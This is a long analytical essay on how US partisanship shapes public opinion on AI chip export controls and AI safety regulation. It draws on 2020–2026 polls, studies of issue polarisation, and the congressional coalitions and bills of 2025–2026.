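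The sales returned to the news in November 2026, when Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigned after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that US intelligence officials believe she was a Chinese spy, which he disputes. Newsweek's *Poll of the Day* (2026) reported that lawmakers of both parties were turning against Lutnick because his department had delayed blacklisting Megaspeed. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November at Trump's urging. By then the debate had shifted to whether to pause the company's sales to China.

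Democratic leaders have sent their voters a fairly clear message against Trump's approval of chip exports. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer said that Trump was "selling out America" by approving Nvidia's H200 chip, according to Fox Business' *Schumer accuses Trump of 'selling out America'*. In May 2026, a Senate Banking Committee document mentioned Trump's purchase of $1 million to $5 million of Nvidia stock alongside the approval that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wanted for sales to China.

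Republican voters have heard leaders of their own party argue for and against restricting chip sales to China. The White House urged Congress in November 2025 to reject a bill that would curb Nvidia's sales, as Burrowes reported in *Polls Show Inflation Weighing On Trump*. But John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, had already criticised the H20 deal. The Washington Examiner's *Nvidia sellout to China threatens US national security*, an opinion article, described the H200 decision as a rare case in which both the party's foreign policy hawks and its more isolationist wing openly opposed Trump.

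### What dislike of Trump would predict

Trump has loosened export controls on AI chips. If Democrats react against him, their support for the controls should have risen since then. Republican support should have fallen if Republicans follow him, though that would reflect loyalty to Trump rather than dislike of Democrats. If both effects were strong, Democrats would now support the controls more than Republicans do.

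A modest reaction to Trump would narrow the gap between the parties but leave Republicans ahead. A poll that still shows Republicans ahead therefore rules out only a large reaction. Detecting a modest one requires knowing where each party stood before he changed course.

### Opinion when nobody is named

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked 1,023 likely voters about three chip bills on 18 June 2026, six months after the H200 decision. The party figures come from its *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026). The questions in its *Export Control Toplines* (2026) did not mention Trump, Nvidia or Huang. The last row of the table comes from a survey of 1,000 registered voters that YouGov ran from 1 to 5 May for American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China.

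| View | Democrats | Republicans | Republican lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the AI OVERWATCH Act (more congressional oversight of chip exports to countries of concern) | 63% | 72% | 9 |
| Support the MATCH Act (companies in allied countries must follow US rules against selling chipmaking equipment to China) | 59% | 77% | 18 |
| Support the Chip Security Act (exporters must add checks and report signs that chips are going to banned users) | 57% | 68% | 11 |
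| Keeping powerful AI from America's enemies matters more than innovation | 66% | 69% | 3 |
| Restricting chip sales for national security matters more than helping companies sell abroad | 64% | 66% | 2 |
| Ban all AI chip sales to China | 50% | 67% | 17 |

Republicans were more supportive than Democrats on every question, so the parties' voters did not switch positions when their leaders did. The gap between the parties on each AIPI question has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the Republican lead is clear on the MATCH Act and borderline on the AI OVERWATCH Act. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress more say over decisions made by Trump's officials, although the question did not point this out, and 72 percent of Republicans still supported it.

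Some of the difference comes from Democrats who had no opinion. The AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Crosstabs* (2026) put the share who were unsure at 23 to 26 percent of Democrats and 16 to 20 percent of Republicans, depending on the bill. Among people who took a side, the Republican leads shrink:

- AI OVERWATCH Act: from 9 points to 5
- MATCH Act: from 18 points to 14
- Chip Security Act: from 11 points to 8

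AIPI described each bill in a sentence and gave no argument against it, so its poll probably overstates overall support. AIPI also asked whether restricting chip sales or helping companies sell chips should take priority, and Democrats and Republicans gave nearly identical answers. Answers differed far more by age. Voters under 35 were almost evenly split, with 43 percent for restrictions and 41 percent for helping companies, while those aged 65 and over chose restrictions by 76 percent to 16.

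American Compass gave respondents arguments for and against selling AI chips to China and asked whether the United States should do so. It then offered all of them a compromise of selling only chips a year or two behind the best. In the end, 38 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans chose the compromise, and 12 percent of Democrats supported selling even the most advanced chips.

The compromise closely resembles Trump's policy of selling China the H200 but withholding Blackwell chips. When presented without his name, it was more popular with Democrats than with Republicans, two-thirds of whom wanted to sell China no AI chips. Few voters in either party could have been basing their answers on Trump's position, unless they were mistaken about what he had done.

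American Compass also counted "China hawks", voters who call China a rival or adversary, would keep out Chinese investment, and oppose chip exports to China. They made up 39 percent of voters, while 12 percent took the friendlier view on all three questions. Because the definition includes opposition to chip exports, the label can't explain opinion on chips. Supporting chip restrictions is, however, compatible with wanting better relations. When asked about Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing, 55 percent of the hawks preferred a deal for more economic cooperation, and 24 percent preferred a hard line.

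### The same question since 2020

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs has asked in several years whether the government should prohibit American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China. The question covers more than AI chips, but the Council asked it both before and after Trump loosened controls:

- 2020, under Trump: 74 percent in favour
- March 2021, under Biden: 71 percent
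- March 2026, under Trump again: about 70 percent

The 2020 figure comes from *Experts favor banning Huawei from US 5G market*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The 2021 figure comes from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans and US-China Trade Relations*. The latest figure comes from a poll of 1,025 adults that the Chicago Council ran with NPR and Ipsos, which Montanaro (2026) reported in *As Trump goes to China*.

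Support for restricting sales of advanced technology to China held steady while opinion on ordinary trade reversed over the same years. Majorities in 2020 and 2021 favoured reducing trade with China even if prices rose, but by 2026, 62 percent were opposed. Montanaro attributes the change to tariffs and the cost of living.

However, total support for the ban could stay steady even if Democrats became more supportive than Republicans. In 2020, 67 percent of Democrats and 85 percent of Republicans supported it. If Democratic support had since risen to 77 percent and Republican support had fallen to 75 percent (both figures are invented), the average of the two parties would still be 76 percent.

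The party figures from 2020 are still useful because Trump was then restricting Chinese technology. Dislike of him should have lowered Democrats' support for the ban in 2020 and raised it in 2026, shrinking the 18-point Republican lead. The closest later measurements are the 17-point lead on a complete chip ban and the leads of 9 to 18 points on AIPI's bills. Those questions differ too much from the Council's to rule out a change of several points, but they make a large one unlikely.

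### Questions about Trump and Jensen Huang

Polls that name Trump or Huang mostly date from the November 2026 scandal and mainly concern Huang's conduct and his job. In a poll of 13 to 16 November, 54 percent of Americans thought the affair had compromised national security and 17 percent thought it hadn't, according to YouGov's *54% of Americans think Jensen Huang's affair with Alice Huang has compromised ...* (2026). Two weeks later, 19 percent approved of Trump's involvement in reinstating Huang and 60 percent disapproved, according to YouGov's *Americans are about twice as likely to say reinstating Jensen Huang was ...* (2026).

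Rasmussen Reports' *Nvidia Scandal* found a smaller majority against Trump among respondents who had an opinion. In its survey of 1,121 likely voters on 30 November and 1 December, 32 percent said the administration's push to reinstate Huang was justified, 48 percent disagreed and 21 percent weren't sure.

Trump's supporters can't all have backed him on this. If Republicans made up 30 percent of YouGov's sample and everyone who approved was a Republican, then 63 percent of Republicans approved (19 ÷ 30), and more than a third disapproved or had no opinion. The Rasmussen figures are consistent with much higher Republican support, since 32 percent is roughly the size of the whole party.

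On 23 November, Common Dreams' *New Poll* (2026) reported that surveyed voters wanted to pause Nvidia's chip sales to China and broadly supported government investigations of Nvidia, Huang and Trump. Someone alarmed by the alleged spying could want both without disliking Trump, so supporting both is not a sign of backlash. The poll came in the middle of the scandal, when support for a pause was likely to be unusually high.

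None of these overall figures shows whether Democrats became more likely than Republicans to want controls. Opinions about whether Huang should keep his job are also a poor measure of opinions about exports. A Democrat could be appalled that Trump intervened for a chief executive and still think it sensible to sell China older chips, while a Republican could want Huang gone and the sales stopped because she distrusts China.

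### Why the parties did not change places

Opinions about China best explain why Republicans still support the controls more than Democrats do. In *Republicans and Democrats Split on China Policy*, Kafura and Smeltz found that Republicans already held more negative views of China in 2021, years before the argument over the H20 chip. In the American Compass survey, 57 percent of Democrats wanted to encourage Chinese companies to invest in the United States, compared with 26 percent of Republicans.

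Democrats do not object to technology bans in general. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2022) found that 84 percent of Democrats and 85 percent of Republicans favoured prohibiting sales of sensitive high-tech products to Russia, which had just invaded Ukraine. Two years earlier, the partisan gap on China had been 18 points. AIPI's results are also consistent with a gap that is specific to China. The MATCH Act had the largest partisan gap and was the only item whose description named China, while the two questions about priorities mentioned "enemies" or "national security" and had almost no gap. However, some Democrats may have disliked the MATCH Act because it also puts pressure on allies.

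Democrats, however, have warmed to China in recent years, which should have reduced their support for export controls. If dislike of Trump increased it at the same time, the two effects could have cancelled out and left the gap about the same. The polls can't rule this out, because none of them followed the same people over time and recorded their feelings about both Trump and China.

Many people may also not know that Trump loosened the controls. In the NPR poll, only 42 percent of Americans said they followed news about US-China relations at least somewhat closely. Barber and Pope's research suggests that many Republicans would have followed Trump had they known. Lack of awareness would therefore help explain why 67 percent of Republicans wanted a complete ban five months after he approved the H200, as might open dissent from Republican politicians.

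Dislike of Trump could even lower Democratic support for export controls if Democrats don't know his position on them. Trump is better known for his tariffs on China than for chip licences, and 83 percent of Democrats oppose raising those tariffs. A Democrat who assumes he is equally tough on chips might reject export controls because she thinks they are his policy. This effect would be the opposite of the prediction but consistent with the polls. To test for it, pollsters would have to ask people whether they think Trump supports export controls.

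A poll that doesn't mention Trump can detect a reaction to him only among people who already know his position. In American Compass's May poll, which didn't mention him, Democrats were 9 points more likely than Republicans to choose selling older chips. American Compass could repeat the question and tell a random half of the sample that this is Trump's policy. If Republicans in that half were more likely than Democrats to choose it, that would suggest the May respondents hadn't reacted to Trump because they didn't know his position.

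The American Compass and AIPI polls both came before the scandal. In Rasmussen's survey, only a fifth of voters had no opinion on Trump's part in it. Democrats who learned in November that Trump was on Nvidia's side may now support chip controls more strongly than they did in June.

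## How AI could become a settled partisan issue

Many voters do not seem to know that Trump loosened the limits on chip sales. In *Trump and AI*, the AI Policy Institute's September poll, 32 percent could not say whether he puts innovation or safety first. Issues become partisan in large part because voters learn such things. Politicians take opposing sides, voters find out which party is on which side, and some voters move towards their own party or away from the other. Politicians then have less reason to compromise, because their own supporters would object.

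Support for AI safety rules can depend heavily on what people have heard about who backs them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 percent of each party supports mandatory safety tests, and that Republicans become 30 percentage points less likely to support them after learning that Democrats are leading the campaign.

- If 20 percent of Republicans learn this, their party's support falls by 0.20 × 30 = 6 points, to 64 percent.
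- If 80 percent learn it, support falls by 0.80 × 30 = 24 points, to 46 percent.

The partisan gap can quadruple without anyone reacting more strongly than before, because more people have heard which party backs a rule. A small gap can mean that people don't mind which party backs it, or only that few of them know. A partisan issue is settled when most people know where the parties stand and the gap lasts from one president to the next. Worry about AI is not yet settled in this sense, since Pew found that Republicans were more worried than Democrats under Biden, but that the two parties were equally worried by 2025.

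### Four triggers

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how state legislatures handled AI between 2019 and 2022, when some AI bills won votes from both parties. They describe four things that can trigger a partisan split:

- the problem that a bill's sponsors say they want to solve
- the policy tool they choose, such as a disclosure rule or a ban
- the stakeholders who argue for and against the bill
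- the policy area it falls into, such as policing or consumer protection

In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed the survey. The table gives some of the answers.

| Trigger | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Problem | Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
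| Policy tool | Prefer formal government regulation to looser oversight or self-regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Policy area | Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Policy area | Risks outweigh benefits in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| Policy area | Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Republicans thought it much more important than Democrats did to listen to private companies. Democrats gave more weight to international bodies and, in general, to academics. But on AI's social and ethical effects, both parties ranked academics second out of seven stakeholder groups on average.

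Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans answered, so the gaps between the parties have a margin of error of roughly 18 points. The splits over formal regulation, policing and weapons are too large to be chance. The agreement on ethical risks is less certain, because a survey this small could easily miss a gap of 10 or 15 points. The response rate was also only about 2 percent, and legislators interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

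Legislators were already 36 points apart on autonomous weapons four years before Trump attacked Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon. If voters were similarly divided, Hegseth's name did not cause all of the 64-point gap that Change Research found in March 2026.

### Two votes in Colorado

Colorado passed two AI laws a year apart, one on a party-line vote and the other with support from both parties. Jacobson and colleagues compared them using votes, hearings and testimony.

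| | Insurance pricing, 2021 | Facial recognition, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Racial discrimination | Several, including racial discrimination |
| Policy tool | Insurers test their own systems and report the results | A pause on purchases, interim rules and a working group |
| Stakeholders | Insurers and chambers of commerce against 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, with no academics | Six academics in favour, two industry witnesses against |
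| Policy area | Insurance | Policing and schools |
| Vote | Party line | Bipartisan |

The facial recognition law was stricter than the insurance law, yet some of the insurance law's most vocal opponents voted for it. Jacobson and colleagues think combining schools with policing helped keep the debate away from the usual arguments about crime. They call this subsystem shopping, which means attaching a new issue to whichever policy area offers the best chance of success.

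The two laws differed on all four triggers, so the comparison can't show which trigger mattered most. Another, simpler explanation is that the insurance law restricted private businesses while the other law restricted government agencies, and many Republicans are more comfortable limiting government than business. Rules on AI developers would be more like the insurance law in that respect.

Agreement can also break down when legislators return to a subject with a tougher bill. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment made some employers report applicants' race and ethnicity. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the earlier agreement was partly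 a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accepted a light rule to avoid a heavier one and Democrats accepted it as a first step.

The voluntary accord that Trump signed with AI companies in September 2026 could also become a partisan issue. Democrats and Republicans can both accept internal controls and outside auditors as long as they are optional. A bill to make them compulsory would force legislators to choose between formal regulation and a looser approach, a choice that already divided them in 2021.

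The stakeholders have also changed since then. In Colorado, the developers' side consisted of a trade association and one company, Clearview AI, which had little lobbying experience. Developers now coordinate their lobbying more. However, the danger of losing control of AI is a new problem, and neither party has spent decades campaigning on it. In the state cases, legislators agreed more easily on new problems, such as systems whose workings nobody could inspect, than on old ones such as racial bias.

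### Climate change

Climate change shows how partisan an issue can become. Republicans have grown much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue that a backlash against Democratic leaders was an important cause. Loyalty to sceptical Republican leaders could also have contributed.

One study combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism for each year from 1986 to 2014, and for each quarter from 2001. It then used software to analyse news coverage over the same period, including cues from each party's leaders. Changes in scepticism were associated with these cues, especially those from Democrats, both among Republicans and in the public as a whole.

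Democrats probably appear in climate news most often when they are proposing expensive laws, so Republicans could have been reacting to the laws rather than to Democrats. To get better evidence of cause and effect, Merkley and Stecula ran a party cue experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The results supported their argument, but an experiment measures a reaction to one message, and the change they want to explain took decades.

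Public opinion follows politicians on some scientific disputes but not all. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that how much news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. He supported the climate finding with comparisons over time and between countries, and with an experiment. His results suggest that people who follow politics closely change their views first, as in the example of Republicans who learn where Democrats stand. They don't show how much of the effect comes from loyalty to conservative leaders and how much from dislike of liberal ones.

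As with climate change, scientists warn of a danger from AI that most people can't check for themselves, and the proposed remedy is to regulate large companies. Merkley and Stecula's argument implies that Republican support for AI rules would fall if prominent Democrats became the main voices for them, even if no Republican leader campaigned against them.

So far, though, the people warning about AI are a more varied group, which in September 2026 included company heads and Republicans such as Mike Rogers as well as Bernie Sanders. Trump, the most prominent partisan voice, was arguing against new rules. A backlash against him would push Democrats towards regulation, which would widen the partisan gap without reducing Republican votes for the rules.

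Some of AI's effects are also easier to see than a changing climate. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reports a September survey of 1,000 people in which Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community by 52 percent to 18. Even Trump's strongest MAGA supporters opposed one, by 42 to 25. People's reasons included the use of natural resources, local disruption and the cost of electricity, and they can judge these without a politician's help. Party cues may therefore sway opinion on data centres less than opinion on testing AI models, since hardly anyone has seen a dangerous model.

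### COVID-19

The pandemic gave researchers a rare chance to study an issue using measures of partisan dislike taken before it existed, so arguments about the virus could not have caused that dislike. For *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans' Political Beliefs* (2020), Druckman, Klar and colleagues surveyed 3,345 Americans in July 2019, measuring their dislike of the other party through thermometer ratings and questions about trust, personal traits and social distance. They interviewed 2,484 of the same people again in April 2020.

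In the second survey, the researchers randomly assigned people to questions about either President Trump's response to COVID-19 or the United States' response. They combined three answers into a rating from 1 to 4, with higher numbers meaning more approval, and left out pure independents. The table shows their model's predicted ratings for people at each end of the dislike scale.

| Party and dislike of the other party | The United States' response | Trump's response |
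|---|---|---|
| Democrats, lowest | 2.42 | 1.96 |
| Democrats, highest | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Republicans, lowest | 1.31 | 1.94 |
| Republicans, highest | 3.11 | 3.14 |

People who most disliked the other party rated the country's response almost exactly as they rated Trump's. The parties' most hostile members were 2.09 points apart on his response (3.14 − 1.05) and 1.95 points apart on the country's (3.11 − 1.16). People with little dislike for the other party distinguished between the two responses. Democrats and Republicans in this group also barely disagreed about Trump, although Druckman and colleagues had expected him to divide everyone.

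The exact figures call for some caution. Few people may have been at the very ends of the scale, and the least hostile Republicans rated the country's response much lower than the least hostile Democrats did, which is odd. Earlier dislike may also be a proxy for strong ideology.

The experiment measured how people rated leaders' performance, not which policies they wanted. Later studies suggest the effects went beyond ratings of leaders. *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a systematic review, covers four studies of vaccination, two from the United States and two from Europe. In all four, at least some results linked greater polarization to fewer people getting vaccinated or intending to. In one, highly polarized Republicans were especially unlikely to say they would get the vaccine.

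The closest parallel in AI is Pew's finding that Democrats trusted "the U.S." to regulate AI less than Republicans did. But COVID-19 moved much faster and required more of people. Everyone had to decide within weeks whether to follow public health advice, and strangers could guess something about a person's politics by whether that person wore a mask. A rule that makes OpenAI test its models would require nothing of ordinary people and give them no similar way to show which side they are on. AI may therefore divide people more slowly. A serious accident that the government had to respond to could speed this up, because people would again be judging Trump's response to an emergency.

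### Which party voters trust with AI

Issue ownership is the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. Pollsters disagreed in 2026 about which party, if either, owned AI.

In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from 27 February to 3 March, 20 percent said Republicans were better on AI and 19 percent said Democrats. Another 33 percent thought neither party was good, and 24 percent saw little difference (Washington Times, 2026). In a New York Times/Siena poll released on 15 September, 42 percent trusted Republicans more and 40 percent Democrats (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*).

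Far more people chose a party in September, but this doesn't show that voters had taken sides since March. NBC's respondents could say that neither party was good or that there was little difference, and 57 percent did. Among people who picked a party, the two polls agree:

- NBC News: 20 ÷ (20 + 19) = 51 percent chose Republicans
- New York Times/Siena: 42 ÷ (42 + 40) = 51 percent chose Republicans

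Both leads were well within the margin of error. The NBC question is the better guide to whether a party owns the issue, because respondents could choose neither.

Other polls in late September favoured Democrats on AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes a "significant advantage" for the party in a survey of 1,074 likely voters on 16, 17 and 20 September. On 29 September, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that independents were siding with Democrats on AI, as they were on the economy and international conflicts.

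One possible reason for the difference is that Trump rejected a slowdown on 13 and 14 September. Rasmussen and Quinnipiac released their results after his rejection had become news, while the New York Times/Siena poll came out the next morning, too soon to capture much of a reaction. Ortutay and Sanders reported that 64 percent of adults in AP-NORC's late September survey said AI is developing too fast, so his position could well have made some people trust his party less. But these pollsters used different questions and samples, and none is known to have asked the same people before and after.

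The general mood may also have helped Democrats. Quinnipiac had them 12 points ahead in the race for the House, and people often say the party they plan to vote for is better on most issues. Mood can't be the whole explanation, because Democrats led on every issue except AI in the New York Times/Siena poll, by 7 points on the economy and immigration and by 10 on the deficit. Rothschild points out that both parties' positions on AI kept shifting, which made it hard for voters to know what either would do.

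Independents in Quinnipiac's poll sided with Democrats even though the vast majority disapproved of the party's work in Congress. They may have been choosing the party they disliked less. Such trust could disappear quickly if Democrats won control of the government and became responsible for AI.

Opinions of Trump's own record on AI are firmer. UMass Poll found that 57 percent thought he had handled AI poorly, up 7 points since March, and 23 percent thought he had handled it well. Even so, many voters had not yet connected their opinion of Trump with AI. In the AI Policy Institute's September poll, 29 percent of voters had no opinion of his handling of AI policy, compared with 2 percent who had none of his performance as president.

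### Political messages without a party label

Politicians left AI alone for a long time, even though it seems easy to politicise. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) suggests that talking about AI did not win them active supporters. Its survey covered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024.

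The researchers randomly assigned people to read either nothing or one of three statements about AI and automation from a fictitious politician. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. People then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which matched the three statements. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with people who read nothing.

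| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The statements changed what people wanted in the expected directions, but two of the three made people less willing to act. In the American sample alone, the optimistic and balanced statements each lowered willingness to sign a petition by about 5 points. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad, because the pessimistic statement, which is the most like a campaign for AI rules, did not have this effect. Among people over 65, it raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by nearly 8 points.

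Battiston and colleagues also concluded that the statements reduced polarization, meaning that people willing to sign a petition became more likely to choose the balanced one over the optimistic or pessimistic one. This happened after the optimistic and balanced statements. Statements also tended to weaken people's earlier beliefs. For example, the optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic.

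These results don't measure the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The fictitious politician had no party, so readers had nobody to follow out of loyalty or oppose out of dislike. They also read only one statement, whereas in a real dispute they would hear the other side's reply.

Any effects on policy views had also faded about two months later, when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again. A single message from an unknown politician is easy to forget, but by September 2026 Americans were hearing about AI repeatedly from a president nearly everyone had an opinion about.

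A newer trial may help show how group identity affects views of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, Wang (2026) registered a plan to ask 600 to 800 people to think about their economic group, their cultural group or neither, and then to divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI. Wang planned to finish by 1 November 2026 and has posted no results on the trial registry. The trial does not vary party. Even with 800 people, it could reliably detect a difference in how the two identity groups respond only if that difference were fairly large, about half a standard deviation.

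## What this means for coalitions behind oversight

How long a coalition for AI oversight lasts depends partly on how many of its members want safety rules and how many want to defeat Trump, but polls and roll calls can't distinguish the two groups.

### Shared aims and shared opponents

A coalition can form around a shared aim, where members want the same policy for whatever reason, or around a shared opponent, where members want to stop the same person, party or company but may disagree about policy. Most real coalitions contain both sorts of people. In a hypothetical case, 45 percent of voters support mandatory testing because they fear dangerous AI, and another 15 percent support it because Trump is against it. If Trump endorsed testing, support could fall from 60 to 45 percent, unless enough of his followers joined to offset the loss.

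A coalition united by a shared opponent loses members when that opponent changes position, leaves office or makes peace with some of them. Trump has changed position before. He called the controversy over the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein a hoax and resisted their release, then gave way (Zapler, *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*, 2026). He also dismissed the warnings about AI as a hoax, then signed the voluntary accord with six companies two weeks later (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On 3 December, his AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). His term ends in January 2029 in any case.

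The coalition in Congress held together after Trump signed the accord. Lawmakers put forward their strongest AI bills in the next two months, which suggests they want more than to see him concede. This was only a mild test of the coalition, though, because a voluntary accord gave lawmakers little of what they were asking for.

People who share an aim usually disagree about terms. Some will accept a weaker rule to get a law passed, while others would rather wait. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers, and many safety advocates attacked it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the main bill before Congress and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Both sides wanted regulation, and a change in Trump's position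 would not have settled their dispute.

### What a party label could cost a bill

Most Republicans support several AI rules when a pollster names no party, but some of those majorities might not survive if voters came to see the rules as Democratic. Ma and Miles found that support for a trade agreement fell by 13 points when people read that the other party backed it, or by 10 in their alternative estimate. The table subtracts each figure separately from Republican support in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, as an illustration rather than a forecast.

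| Rule | No party named | After a 10-point drop | After a 13-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress requires safety tests before release | 72% | 62% | 59% |
| Government review is required, not voluntary | 62% | 52% | 49% |
| A ban for now on more powerful AI (the alternative is no regulation) | 56% | 46% | 43% |

In both cases, mandatory testing keeps its Republican majority and the ban loses its Republican majority. Required review could keep or lose its majority, since the poll's margin of error for Republicans is about 5 points.

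These figures assume that every Republican hears the cue. If only some do, the majority disappears when the share who hear it, multiplied by the drop, exceeds the rule's lead over 50 percent. With a 13-point drop, the thresholds are:

- Ban: 6 ÷ 13 = 46 percent of Republicans would have to hear that Democrats back it
- Required review: 12 ÷ 13 = 92 percent
- Mandatory testing: 22 ÷ 13 is more than 1, so the majority would survive even if everyone heard

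Support for mandatory testing is less secure if Republican leaders also campaign against it. Opposition from people's own party lowered support for the trade agreement by 19 points. Assuming this effect would add to the 13-point drop from Democratic sponsorship, Republican support for testing would fall from 72 to 40 percent. On these numbers, a popular rule would keep majority support among Republicans if Democrats sponsored it, but not if Republican leaders also opposed it.

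A trade agreement is a rough stand-in for an AI bill. Some Republicans in the June poll may already have known that Democrats favoured testing, in which case the 72 percent figure includes part of the drop.

A rule can lose majority support among Republicans and still be popular overall. If 70 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans supported required review, about 60 percent of the two parties combined would support it. But a Republican senator must win a Republican primary before the general election, so may care more about support among Republicans than about combined support.

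### The vote against a moratorium

The widest coalition so far on AI policy formed in the Senate on 1 July 2025, when senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. Republican leaders had put the moratorium in the bill, and the House version would have stopped states from enforcing such laws for ten years. Marsha Blackburn, who had briefly agreed to a five-year compromise, offered the amendment to remove it.

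The near-unanimous vote may overstate agreement across party lines, because it was an easy one to cast. Once Blackburn abandoned the compromise, the moratorium was likely to fail, and even Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it. Republicans could protect state AI laws by removing one provision and still pass the president's bill. All but three of them voted for the bill a few hours later. One of the three was Thom Tillis, who had cast the only vote to keep the moratorium.

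Opposition to Trump can't explain the coalition, since nearly all the Republicans in it supported him that same day. Its members shared the narrow aim of stopping Congress from blocking state laws without replacing them. Blackburn wanted to keep state protections for children, and for musicians whose voices AI can imitate, until Congress had passed its own. A senator with that view could later accept preemption as part of a federal law, but Democrats who think state rules should always be allowed to go further than federal ones could not.

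### Allies with different bills

*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that lawmakers from both parties were working together on AI by September 2026. In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In the House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran had a bill, and Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte had a broader one, the FRONTIER Act.

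The senators most worried about AI did not all want the same thing. In a single week, Hawley was promoting his safety bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing a bill on emergency shutdowns. Senators expected none of these proposals to advance, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Hawley and Sanders both fear what AI companies are building and distrust the people in charge, but they would still have to agree on whether to test the most advanced systems or prohibit them.

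Outside Congress, an alliance including the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the progressive group Public Citizen agreed on specific demands in a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding safety standards set by government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They blamed AI companies for breaking the public's trust and did not criticise Trump or either party. None of their demands depends on Trump being in office, so this is about as close as AI politics has come to a coalition based purely on shared aims.

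None of this activity produced a law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the election. The Senate blocked Kennedy's bill that month. Cross-party support was enough to get bills out of committee, but party leaders decide which bills the whole House votes on.

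### The bills of December 2026

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on the most advanced AI models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
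|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before each release | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |

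Hashim and colleagues, who favour strict rules, judged the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and so in effect ban fully automated AI research.

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the bills and the only one with any Republican support. Maloy, a Republican, represents Utah, where the White House had tried to stop Republicans from passing a state AI safety bill. She said in the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, that the bill gives companies clear rules, brings in outsiders to check their work and "leaves room for Utah and other states". Jacobs stressed that the companies could not police themselves.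 Their reasons for supporting the bill differ, but neither mentioned Trump, and both reasons would still hold if he changed his position.

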